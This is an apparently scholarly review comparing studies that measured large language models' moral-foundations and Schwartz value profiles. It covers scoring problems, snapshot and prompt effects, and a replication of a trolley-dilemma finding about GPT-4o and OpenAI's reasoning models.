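On average, people give 3.23 to the purity statement that one should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed, and 2.15 to the one that calls some acts wrong because they are unnatural. A model that agrees with both statements scores 3.23 + 2.15 = 5.38 points. A model that agrees with the first and rejects the second scores 3.23 + 2.85 = 6.08, a higher purity score even though it endorses purity less.

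The score therefore measures how often a model's answer falls on the same side of the midpoint as the average person's. Because it does not measure how much weight the model gives to a foundation, it cannot be part of a value profile. The formula also counts a refusal as disagreement.

The totals can't be rescaled into ordinary MFQ-30 scores, and even the number of statements they cover is uncertain. American moderates average about 3.4 per fairness item, which would total about 20 points across all six items, but the best model scored only 13.3. The totals therefore probably cover only some of the items.

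In the second test, the model sees two statements and picks the more moral one. It earns a point if it picks the one that people rated higher. The two tests give very different results for the same models:

| MFQ-30 items | Agree or disagree | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 58.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 | 56.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.7 | 12.4 |
| Zephyr | 54.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 49.9 | 9.6 |

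Llama 2 ranks first in one test and last in the other. Its purity score is the highest of the five models in the first test and zero in the second. No foundation has a score above 3.0 in the second test, which suggests that the test uses three pairs per foundation. If so, random guessing would score 7.5 points in total on average, slightly below Llama 2's 8.0.

Ji and colleagues conclude that some models recognize patterns or keywords without deeply understanding moral statements. The scoring could explain at least part of the reversal more simply. In the first test, a model gets credit when its answer is on the right side of the midpoint, while in the second it must rank two statements that may both be on the same side.

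### GPT-3.5 Turbo

Three of the five studies tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, and each used a different snapshot. One of the three, MoralBench, doesn't produce a profile, so only two results can be compared.

The two studies reach opposite results. Tlaie reports that all models except Llama 2 score high on care and fairness and lower on loyalty, authority and purity, and calls this a strong liberal bias. In Duan and colleagues' data, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores higher on purity than on fairness, and its profile is much closer to that of conservatives (a distance of 1.52) than to that of liberals (4.95). Generally high ratings do not explain this, because after subtracting each profile's own mean, the distances are still 1.37 to conservatives and 4.02 to liberals.

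The gap between the March (0301) and June (0613) snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo does not establish that OpenAI made the model more liberal. The two results for text-davinci-003 show that differences in procedure alone can produce a gap of this size. Duan and colleagues' few runs are a weaker basis than Tlaie's 20, but their scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly vary, with standard deviations between 0 and 0.36 points.

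Nobody can settle the question by giving both snapshots the same prompts, because OpenAI has shut them down. However, Tlaie's raw outputs are public, so another researcher could recover the five scores for the June snapshot and at least measure the disagreement.

### GPT-4

Three papers include the snapshot gpt-4-0613, which should make it the best case for a comparison, but they don't provide two profiles of it to compare. Nunes and colleagues gave it the whole MFQ-30 but report the consistency of its answers, not its average scores. Ji and colleagues report scores for its agreement with people. Duan and colleagues report its results on other tests but leave it out of their table of questionnaire scores.

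The two remaining studies used different models. Almeida and colleagues tested gpt-4-0314, the earlier snapshot. Tlaie tested gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09, which OpenAI released as a separate model, but labeled it "GPT-4" in the figure. Any claim about the values of "GPT-4" that draws on all these papers therefore combines results from three models.

Tlaie also places GPT-4 Turbo in the group with a heavy liberal bias, yet describes it as the model that best represents the average US citizen. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, though they can both be true if GPT-4 Turbo is the least liberal model in that group. A later author could quote either one alone.

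Nunes and colleagues have published their code and data. Averaging GPT-4's usable answers from about 180 runs would produce the missing profile without requiring access to the model.

### Llama 2

The published results for Llama 2 differ but don't contradict each other, because they concern different models and answer different questions. Tlaie found the 7B model closest to conservatives. Ji and colleagues gave first place to a 70B model, which may be the base or the chat version. Nunes and colleagues got no usable results from the 70B chat model.

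Leaving "chat" out of a model's name can matter more than leaving out any other part. In Duan and colleagues' scores, the 70B base model averages 0.80 over the five foundations and the 70B chat model 2.80. On fairness, the difference is 3.22 points on a five-point scale. The base model's fairness score of 0.17 may reflect unscorable replies and should not be read as a rejection of fairness. Given the standard deviation, the three totals behind it were probably 0, 0 and 3 out of 30. Base models often don't answer in the required format, and a program that records such replies as 0 would produce totals like these. Duan and colleagues do not mention how they treated unscorable replies when they describe the test. The nearest-group calculation still labels this model "libertarian", but only because libertarians have the lowest average scores of the four groups.

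Llama-2-70B-chat failed in Nunes and colleagues' study because the conversation exceeded the maximum length that the model can process. Each conversation contained the 30 items, two check items, 68 vignettes and the model's own replies, and the model repeated each item instead of returning only the number. Duan and colleagues got scores from a model of the same name because they asked each item separately, so long replies could not accumulate. Almeida and colleagues also used the 70B chat model, through the same Amazon service as Nunes and colleagues. A model's ability to answer a questionnaire therefore depends on how much of it the researcher sends at once.

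Tlaie classifies the 7B model as conservative but reports that its answers varied significantly, which makes its position less certain. Both chat models in Duan and colleagues' table are also nearest to conservatives, but this may be weak support because text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are too. If one procedure gives every instruction-tuned model the same label, the label may reflect the procedure.

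It is also unclear which model Tlaie tested, because the paper does not specify whether it was the base or chat version. Tlaie ran the open models on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Seven billion weights at the usual two bytes each would take up 14 GB, so the laptop probably ran a compressed copy. Compression rounds the weights, which can change some answers. Tlaie also gives the number of models as eight but names only seven.

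Duan and colleagues' table gives results for the 13B and 70B chat models under the same template. Care ranks first and purity second for the 13B model, while fairness ranks first and care second for the 70B model. The 70B model's care score has a standard deviation of 0.69, so with only about three runs, part of the 1.22-point difference in care may be chance. Several of the paper's tables for generated text also give identical values for Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-70B-chat to two decimal places, so one set of results is probably a copy of the other.

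### Questionnaire order

Nunes and colleagues changed one feature of their procedure on purpose. In 100 conversations per model, the questionnaire came before the vignettes, and in another 100 it came after them. To see whether this mattered, they compared Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how closely the items of a scale go together. For a scale with k items,

α = k/(k − 1) · (1 − Σσᵢ²/σ_T²),

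where σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to item i and σ_T² is the variance of the total score. If respondents who rate one care item highly also rate the others highly, the total varies a lot and alpha approaches 1. Psychologists often ask for at least 0.7.

GPT-4's alphas on the MFQ-30 were significantly lower when the vignettes came first (t(22) = 5.49, p < 0.001). Claude 2.1, the other model with usable results, showed no significant difference in alpha. However, 41 of its 100 runs were unusable when the vignettes came first, compared with one when the questionnaire came first.

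This is evidence that earlier material in a conversation changes how a model answers the MFQ-30. The published comparison concerns alpha, not the five scores, and alpha can fall while every average stays the same, so it doesn't show that GPT-4's profile changed.

Alpha may have fallen partly because some answers stopped varying. With the vignettes first, GPT-4's answers to five of the 30 items were the same in every usable run. Park and colleagues call this uniformity the "correct answer" effect. With the questionnaire first, only the answers to the check item about math never varied. An item whose answers never vary cannot vary with the others, so it lowers alpha.

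Alpha is therefore a poor measure of whether a profile is reproducible. In human studies, it compares people with each other, but here the "respondents" are repeated runs of one model. If all runs gave identical answers, the profile would be perfectly reproducible, but both variances would be zero and alpha would be undefined. Claude 2.1, for example, gave one fixed answer to each of the 30 items when the questionnaire came first, and to half of them when it came second. Its average alpha was only 0.46, compared with 0.81 for GPT-4 and 0.74 for people. Nunes and colleagues attribute the low alpha to these fixed answers.

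### Questionnaire answers and vignette ratings

Nunes and colleagues mainly asked whether questionnaire scores predict how wrong a model rates concrete acts. They do to some extent in people, who tend to judge disloyal acts more harshly if they rate loyalty as important. Nunes and colleagues used the five MFQ-30 scores from each run to predict the average vignette rating for each foundation in the same run. They included liberty, which only the vignettes cover, and split care into emotional and physical harm.

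For GPT-4, the five foundation scores together explained between 0.8% and 5.9% of the variance in the vignette ratings. In the original human study, they explained 17% to 38%, and the score for the matching foundation was always a significant predictor. For GPT-4, only the loyalty score significantly predicted the ratings of its matching vignettes. For Claude 2.1, the purity score predicted the ratings for all seven kinds of vignette, but no other foundation's score predicted the ratings of its matching vignettes. Nunes and colleagues call both models hypocrites because they endorse values in the abstract but do not apply them in concrete cases.

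The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because people differ from each other in lasting ways that show up in both questionnaires. Runs of one model share the same weights, and much of the variation between them comes from random sampling. Suppose a model valued loyalty at 3.0 and judged disloyal acts accordingly, with slight random noise in every answer. Its loyalty scores would vary between runs only by chance and would not predict its answers to the vignettes, even though the model applied its values consistently.

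Nunes and colleagues could reply that both questionnaires were part of one conversation. The model's context included its earlier answers when it rated the vignettes, so it could have stayed consistent with them. The result is therefore informative about single conversations, where knowing that GPT-4 scored a little higher on fairness in one run is almost no help in predicting how it will judge cheating a moment later. Whether a model's average profile predicts its average judgments is a separate question. Each model supplies only one data point for it, so researchers would have to give both questionnaires to many models and check whether those with higher fairness scores also judge cheating more harshly.

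## Profiles from Schwartz's value questionnaires

Published moral foundations profiles are hard to reconcile, and the questionnaire may be part of the reason. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) offers a second test of reproducibility. Researchers who use it usually correct for a tendency to rate every item high, and several have compared models with the same sample of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

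### The circle and centring

Schwartz's ten basic values form a circle with four sectors:

- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation and hedonism;
- self-enhancement: achievement and power;
- conservation: security, conformity and tradition;
- self-transcendence: benevolence (care for people one is close to) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

Self-transcendence lies opposite self-enhancement, and openness lies opposite conservation, so people who rate power highly tend to rate universalism lower. The 57-item version, the PVQ-RR, has three items for each of its 19 narrower values.

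Respondents rate each portrait from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Four of the six labels express some similarity, so the scale invites high ratings. Centring corrects for this by subtracting the respondent's own mean rating m from each value score xᵢ:

cᵢ = xᵢ − m.

In this invented example, each sector has the same number of items.

| | Self-transcendence | Openness | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Mean |
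|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 5.50 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| B, raw | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| C, raw | 5.00 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| A, centred | +1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| B, centred | +1.00 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| C, centred | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0 |

A and B differ by one point on every raw score but have identical scores after centring. However, centred scores show only relative priorities, so a model that answers 6 to every item and one that answers 1 to every item both score zero on every value. Centring shifts all the values in a profile by the same amount, so their order does not change.

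*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) and *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) centred the scores, as did two 2024 studies by Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* and *Embedded values-like shape ethical reasoning of large language models*. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) analysed raw ratings instead.

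| Study | Models | Items | Runs per prompt | Temperature | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, August 2023 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Claude 2 | 57 | 10 | product default | yes |
| Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, November 2023 | the same four names | 57 | 20 | unstated | yes |
| Rozen and colleagues | GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | 57 | 300 | 0 and 0.7 | yes |
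| Segerer | Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o, DeepSeek R1 | 40 | unstated | unstated | no |
| Huang and colleagues | ten models, five American and five Chinese | 40 | 10 | 0, or 0.01 where 0 was not allowed | yes |

### Which prompts produce the circle

Rozen and colleagues asked whether a model's answers have the same structure as people's answers. They treated each run as one respondent and calculated the correlation between each pair of the 19 values across 300 runs. They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map on which strongly correlated values lie close together. In human data, the values form a rough circle on this map. They rotated and shifted each model's map to fit the human one and added up the squared distances that remained between matching values, so a smaller sum means a better fit.

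They placed all 57 items in one prompt and varied the instruction before them. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions and a request not to elaborate. Other prompts told the model to answer as a person with a given title and surname, a person of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby, or a character it had described beforehand. The "value anchor" prompt told it to answer as a person who holds one particular value, for example "obeying all rules and laws". Each cell gives the misfit at temperature 0 and then at 0.7.

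| | Basic | Name | Demographic | Character | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.11 / 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
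| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.23 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.10 / 0.11 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.19 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.17 |

The value anchor fits best, or ties for best, in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and temperature. The basic prompt, which is closest to what most studies of value profiles use, usually fits worst.

A profile can be reproducible even if it fits poorly under the basic prompt. Correlations across runs, like Cronbach's alpha, are informative only if the runs differ, and with this prompt only the male and female wording of the items changed. Rozen and colleagues report that the basic prompt produced either negligible variation or different answers to items about the same value. Only the different answers are evidence against a profile.

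The good fit under the value anchor also needs careful interpretation, because here the researchers supplied the variation. Naming one value raised its score most, raised the scores of its neighbours on the circle, and lowered those of the opposite values. The models have evidently learned which values go together in people. But the average over all 300 runs is an average over characters that the researchers chose, so it should not be compared with a profile from a plain questionnaire as if both described the model's default answers. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model is not an individual with coherent priorities, although suitable prompts can make it imitate a population of such individuals.

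For the two Llama models, they also presented the items one at a time instead of all at once. This did not change the fit in a consistent direction. With names at temperature 0.7, the 8B model's misfit fell from 0.57 to 0.37, and the 70B model's rose from 0.44 to 0.69. For three of the four prompts, each model's one-at-a-time figures are identical at both temperatures, so some of them may be copies.

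The order of the values was more stable than the correlations between them. For many combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation with the human order exceeded 0.8. The exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt, for which it was very low.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in earlier studies

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same questionnaire in August 2023 and compared its answers with the same human sample, but they used a different prompt. They told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each statement matched the style the creators wanted. The answers therefore show what the model outputs when asked about its designers' intentions.

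The table compares GPT-4 with people. The last two columns are Rozen and colleagues' published scores at temperature 0 minus the human means. Where a value has subvalues, the cell gives their range. "Face" means protecting one's public image.

| | Designers' intention, August 2023 | Answering as a named person | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | higher | +0.16 to +0.68 | +0.62 to +1.08 |
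| Self-direction | higher | +0.06 to +0.08 | −0.01 to +0.12 |
| Achievement | lower | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Face | lower | +0.25 | −0.33 |
| Security | lower | +0.20 to +0.32 | −0.07 to +0.09 |
| Power | lower | −1.42 to −1.27 | −0.74 to −0.58 |

All three procedures score GPT-4 higher than people on universalism and lower on power. Their results differ in direction on face and security, and their apparent agreement on achievement depends on differences of 0.02 or less. The August study used the human median and Rozen and colleagues used the mean, which may explain such small gaps but probably not the reversals.

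In that first study, all four models scored above the human median on universalism and below it on power, achievement and face. They split on benevolence and conformity. The published heatmap shows t-values, which are the differences divided by their uncertainty across the ten runs. A tiny difference can get a deep colour if the runs hardly vary, so the heatmap doesn't show how far apart two profiles are.

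The same group repeated the questionnaire in November 2023 with 20 runs per model, which comes close to a rerun. GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 again scored high on universalism and self-direction and low on power. But Hadar-Shoval and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored above the human median on power, after scoring below it in August. It also scored above the median on tradition and below it on self-direction. In a dilemma about flu vaccines, GPT-3.5 chose the option representing power in 90% of runs, which fits its new score, but it mostly chose universalism in a second dilemma. The abstract of the November paper lists power and tradition as less important to the models than to people and does not mention that GPT-3.5 was an exception.

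Both papers list the August 3 version of OpenAI's models. If the November tests did use that version, an official version change did not cause the reversal. However, the researchers ran the models in browser tabs, where they could not control the serving layer.

The August study's reliability check could not have detected this. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues split the runs into halves and found an agreement of 0.851, which they rate as good to excellent. They calculated it on the mean score over all 57 items, and its confidence interval is as wide as one would expect from 20 pairs of runs. It therefore seems to measure the stability of the models' general rating levels, which centring removes.

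### Convergence among newer models

Huang and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5, and found similar value profiles. The models ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest, and power, achievement and tradition lowest. Correlations between pairs of models exceeded 0.85, except for pairs with Gemini, which averaged 0.70. Among the 47 people who took the same test, correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

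The study is unusually careful about wording. Five language models each rewrote the instructions, and the study gave each version to every model ten times, with the items in a new random order each time. The rewrites differ in content as well as style. One replaces "like me" with "aligned with my approach", and another has the model answer as an individual reflecting on its internal state. Three of the five name Schwartz, which reveals what the test measures.

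Huang and colleagues measure the effect of prompt wording with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation across prompts divided by the mean, which was 9.3% for the questionnaire. If that refers to raw ratings, a value with a mean rating of 4 had a standard deviation of about 0.37 points across prompts, enough to change the order of values with similar ratings. All the correlations between models come from scores averaged over the five prompts. They show that averaged profiles agree, but profiles from a single prompt may not agree as closely.

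Huang and colleagues also gave the models a validated Chinese translation of the questionnaire. Correlations between the English and Chinese profiles ranged from 0.954 for Seed-1.6 to 0.991 for Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi-K2, although moral foundations scores can vary with language. The researchers compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 for four models on a separate task, in which models choose actions in scenarios taken from Reddit posts, and found no significant difference. They did not repeat the questionnaire at other temperatures.

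In Rozen and colleagues' scores, no value in GPT-4's profile moved by more than 0.10 between temperatures 0 and 0.7, under either the name or the value anchor prompt. With value anchors, no Gemini Pro score moved by more than 0.16. With names, however, Gemini Pro's score for caring benevolence fell from 1.56 to −0.10, from third place to thirteenth, and the rank correlation between its profiles at the two temperatures is about 0.56. The cause is unclear, but a model's profile can evidently be stable under one prompt and unstable under another.

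Segerer emphasizes a difference between models, whereas Huang and colleagues emphasize similarity. All three models he tested rated self-transcendence highest, which agrees with the other studies. ChatGPT gave the highest ratings in every sector and DeepSeek the lowest in most. The ratings were not centred, so these differences in level cannot show which model gives more weight to a particular value. Segerer's regression partly makes up for this by estimating a general level for each model and then testing whether DeepSeek departs from its own level on particular values. DeepSeek fell below its own level on self-enhancement, with an estimate of −2.08, but the 95% interval runs from −5.28 to −0.10, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, which is fairly clear.

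Segerer connects this result with collectivist culture, but DeepSeek and Gemini may differ mainly in how they apply a question about people to a chatbot. DeepSeek answered that, as an AI, it has no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini gave a similar disclaimer but chose "a little like me" because developers evaluate its performance.

### Shorter questionnaires and other tasks

Even two versions of the PVQ can order a model's values differently. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models both the 40-item and the 21-item version, and averaged the results over two directions of the answer scale. The rank correlation between the versions averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.42 for the smaller GPT-OSS model to 0.94 for the larger Gemma 3 model. The highest-ranked values were more stable than the rest. Some of the disagreement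 between a PVQ-40 study and a PVQ-21 study therefore comes from the questionnaire version, not from the model or the sampling.

Song and colleagues then measured the probability each model assigned to ready-made replies to real user questions. Human raters had earlier linked these replies to particular values. The resulting order of values correlated at only about 0.3 with either questionnaire. Huang and colleagues report a similar correlation, 0.32, between questionnaire scores and choices in scenarios. Song and colleagues suggest that questionnaire items contain obvious keywords, so models recognize the value being tested and give the socially desirable answer. When they rewrote the items to hide the value, answers about the same value became less consistent. Some of the PVQ's reproducibility may therefore come from how easy its items are to recognize.

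### What a high correlation hides

These papers usually measure agreement by correlation, which ignores differences in level and spread. Centring removes differences in level but not in spread. In the invented example, A and C correlate perfectly although every priority in A is twice as strong as in C, and they still differ after centring. DeepSeek could therefore rate self-enhancement far lower than other models do, as Segerer found, and still correlate with them at more than 0.85, provided they also rate it low.

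GPT-4's published scores under the name prompt at temperature 0 correlate with the human means at about 0.90. Power over people ranks last in both profiles, but GPT-4's score for it is −2.82 and the human mean is −1.40. Overall, GPT-4's scores are spread about 1.7 times as widely as the human means. Part of that difference is expected, because averaging over thousands of people with different priorities pulls the means closer together.

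Much of the 0.90 correlation comes from the two power values, which score far below the rest in both profiles. Without them, the correlation over the remaining 17 values falls to about 0.74. Six values tie at the top of GPT-4's profile at 0.66, including both kinds of benevolence and both kinds of self-direction, probably because the model gave nearly all of these items the maximum rating. Centring cannot recover the order of values that are all rated at the maximum, and a rerun that separates the six by a few hundredths of a point would produce a new ranking without any real change in the model's values.

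For comparison, the value profile of Huang and colleagues' human participants correlated at 0.79 with the published international averages and at 0.91 with the ten models. As with care and fairness in the moral foundations profiles, agreement that benevolence and self-direction rank high and power ranks low reveals little about a particular model, because people in most cultures rank them the same way. The middle of the order and the size of the gaps between values would distinguish one model from another, but the published profiles agree least on these.

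## A direct replication of a published moral finding

Most of the studies compared so far differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say what caused their disagreements. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) removed most of those differences by repeating an experiment from *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025). He used the same prompts and default settings and, for one of the two models, the same dated snapshot.

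The experiment uses two moral dilemmas instead of a questionnaire, so it doesn't produce a value profile. It is still relevant to profiles because the steps from prompt to score are much the same, and the share of "Yes" answers is in effect the score on a single item. Averaging over a full questionnaire reduces the effect of a shift in one item, but not of a change that affects many items at once, such as a higher refusal rate.

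### The original experiment

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians want to minimize overall harm, which favours sacrificing one person in both cases. Deontologists hold that people have rights that others must not violate, even to save more lives.

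Some psychologists link utilitarian judgments in people to deliberate thinking. Pfeffer and colleagues tested whether models with stronger logical abilities also give more utilitarian answers by comparing GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for only a Yes or No and the number of people who would die. They sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times.

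The table shows their results and those of Himmelreich's repetition on 5 March 2026, in percent. "Other" covers replies that discuss the dilemma without deciding.

| Dilemma | Model | Study | Yes | No | Other | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | original | 41.5 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 1.7 |
| | GPT-4o | repetition | 30.3 | 20.7 | 35.3 | 13.7 |
| | o1-mini | original | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
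| | o3-mini | repetition | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | o3 | repetition | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| | GPT-4o mini | repetition | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | original | 0.0 | 89.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| | GPT-4o | repetition | 0.1 | 96.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| | o1-mini | original | 40.1 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 33.1 |
| | o3-mini | repetition | 3.4 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 88.5 |
| | o3 | repetition | 10.2 | 37.1 | 0.3 | 52.4 |
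| | GPT-4o mini | repetition | 7.7 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Pfeffer and colleagues excluded refusals, which they attributed to content restrictions, and found that the Yes rate was almost 60 percentage points higher for o1-mini in both dilemmas. They called this a "utilitarian turn" but acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts. Krügel and Uhl already had evidence that wording could matter. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), they and Ostermaier asked ChatGPT in different words whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for it and sometimes against it.

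### The direction replicated, the size did not

OpenAI had retired o1-mini before the replication, so nobody outside the company could repeat half of the original comparison. Himmelreich used o3-mini, the closest successor to o1-mini, along with the reasoning model o3 and the smaller non-reasoning model GPT-4o mini. Only the GPT-4o results are therefore a rerun, while the others test whether the finding extends to different models.

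The direction of the original result replicated. With the original prompts, both reasoning models answered Yes more often than GPT-4o in both dilemmas.

The replication did not reproduce the size of the original result. GPT-4o's Yes rate on the trolley problem was 11 points lower than in the original, and with 1,000 requests in each study, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. Differences in how replies were sorted can't explain the gap either. Himmelreich tried a second sorting rule, which moved many replies from "Other" to "Refusal" but left the Yes and No counts unchanged.

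Whether GPT-4o's answers changed depends on which replies one counts:

- As a share of all replies, Yes fell from 41.5% to 30.3%.
- Without the refusals, the rule Pfeffer and colleagues used, it fell from 42% to 35%.
- As a share of the replies that clearly say Yes or No, it was 57% in the original and 59% in the repetition.

The main change was that GPT-4o gave a clear answer to 51% of requests, down from 72%. A researcher who kept only clear answers would have reported an almost perfect replication.

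### A shift within nine days

On 14 March, Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the original trolley prompt another 100 times as part of a second experiment. The Yes rate was 14%. If the true rate had still been 30.3%, fewer than one in a thousand such runs would give a result this low. The share of clear answers had fallen again, to 31%. Of those 31 answers, 14 were Yes, but the sample is too small to tell whether the balance between Yes and No had also changed.

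The API reported the same snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, on both days. The change also didn't build up during the first session, where each quarter of the 1,000 requests contained 75 or 76 Yes answers. Independent random draws would be less even, with the highest and lowest quarters typically about 15 answers apart. Himmelreich does not discuss this.

Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI changed its safety filters, but he can't rule out other changes in the serving layer. OpenAI's API returns a system_fingerprint with each response, which identifies the backend configuration. Himmelreich did not record it, and Pfeffer and colleagues do not report it, so the causes of the gap between the studies and the nine-day shift have not been established.

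A partial check may still be possible because Himmelreich also sent the prompts to the alias "gpt-4o", which pointed to the same snapshot in both experiments. He reports only the results for the dated name, but plans to release the raw data when the paper is published. If the alias results show the same drop, an error in one set of requests becomes less likely. New requests are possible only for a short time, because OpenAI plans to shut down o3 on 11 December 2026, and this GPT-4o snapshot and GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027.

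### Seven ways to ask about the lever

The second experiment tested whether the original result depended on the wording of the prompts. Himmelreich's main comparison has four versions of each prompt, and the supplement adds three more for the trolley problem. Each model received each version 100 times. The table groups GPT-4o's answers to the trolley versions by recommendation.

| Version | Pull | Don't pull | Other | Refusal |
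|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: names the problem, "Should I" | 14 | 17 | 48 | 21 |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14 | 14 | 47 | 25 |
| "Should you" instead of "Should I" | 38 | 59 | 3 | 0 |
| "Is it morally permissible" | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Describes the scenario, "Should I" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Describes the scenario, "No or Yes" | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Should I NOT", where No means pull | 55 | 1 | 44 | 0 |

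Two of the three changes in the main comparison make GPT-4o look as utilitarian as the reasoning models. This undermines the claim that a model needs reasoning to give utilitarian answers to the trolley problem.

The two successful changes are not equally informative. Describing the scenario only adds facts, whereas asking what is permissible changes the question, because a person can believe that pulling the lever is allowed without believing that one should do it. Himmelreich calls the rewordings semantically equivalent, which is more accurate for the description than for the permissibility question.

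He also cites GPT-4o mini as a counterexample, because it does not reason and still answered Yes to the original trolley prompt every time. But it also answered Yes 91 times out of 100 when Yes meant *not* pulling the lever, so its answers to this dilemma seem to depend more on the word than on its meaning. The reasoning models still recommended pulling when the labels were flipped, o3-mini in all 100 replies and o3 in 89. Almost all of o3's other replies were refusals. Across the other six versions, o3-mini always recommended pulling, and o3 did so 86% to 98% of the time. This supports Himmelreich's narrower conclusion that, on the trolley problem, reasoning made OpenAI's models more consistent, not more utilitarian.

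### Did refusals drive the result?

According to Himmelreich, "Should I" sounds like a request for advice and triggers safety refusals, which hide GPT-4o's utilitarian default. This explanation fits the high share of replies without a clear answer in March 2026 and the fact that such replies disappeared under two of the rewordings, but other results count against it.

The version that describes the scenario also asks "Should I", and GPT-4o never refused it, so asking for advice is not enough to trigger refusals. The "Should you" wording also eliminated refusals, but 59% of the replies then recommended against pulling the lever. If refusals had only been hiding Yes answers, removing them should have produced a large majority for Yes.

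Refusals also can't explain the gap between GPT-4o and o1-mini in the 2025 paper. GPT-4o gave a clear No in 30.7% of its replies, so even if every evasive or refused reply had been a Yes, its Yes rate would have risen only to 69.3%, still 30 points below o1-mini's.

Missing information probably explains part of the pattern. The original prompt names the trolley problem but does not say what happens if the user pulls the lever. Some of GPT-4o's replies contain a request for this information, including about 50 of the roughly 350 that Himmelreich sorted as "Other". Describing the scenario removes the problem. But the question about permissibility also names the dilemma without describing it and still got 99% "Yes" answers, so missing information is not the whole explanation either.

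A preference for the word "No" may also contribute. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study in which language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". When asked "Should I NOT", GPT-4o recommended pulling in 55 of its 56 clear answers. This fits a preference for the word "No", which meant pulling there, but fits poorly with a preference for inaction. Any preference for the word must be weak, since it vanished once the prompt described the scenario.

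### The footbridge

The footbridge result held up better. The table gives the percentages of Yes, No and refusals, in that order.

| | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 2 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
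| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man in these 400 requests, while both reasoning models sometimes did under every wording. But the reasoning models are not consistently utilitarian. In the 1,000-request runs, excluding refusals as Pfeffer and colleagues did, o1-mini answered Yes 60% of the time, o3-mini 30%, and o3 21%. The o3-mini figure is based on only 115 replies.

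The refusal explanation works better here, but only for one model. When o3-mini stopped refusing, most of its answers became Yes. Asking about permissibility nearly eliminated o3's refusals, and 88% of its answers were then No. A model that refuses might otherwise have answered Yes or No, so researchers can't assume which.

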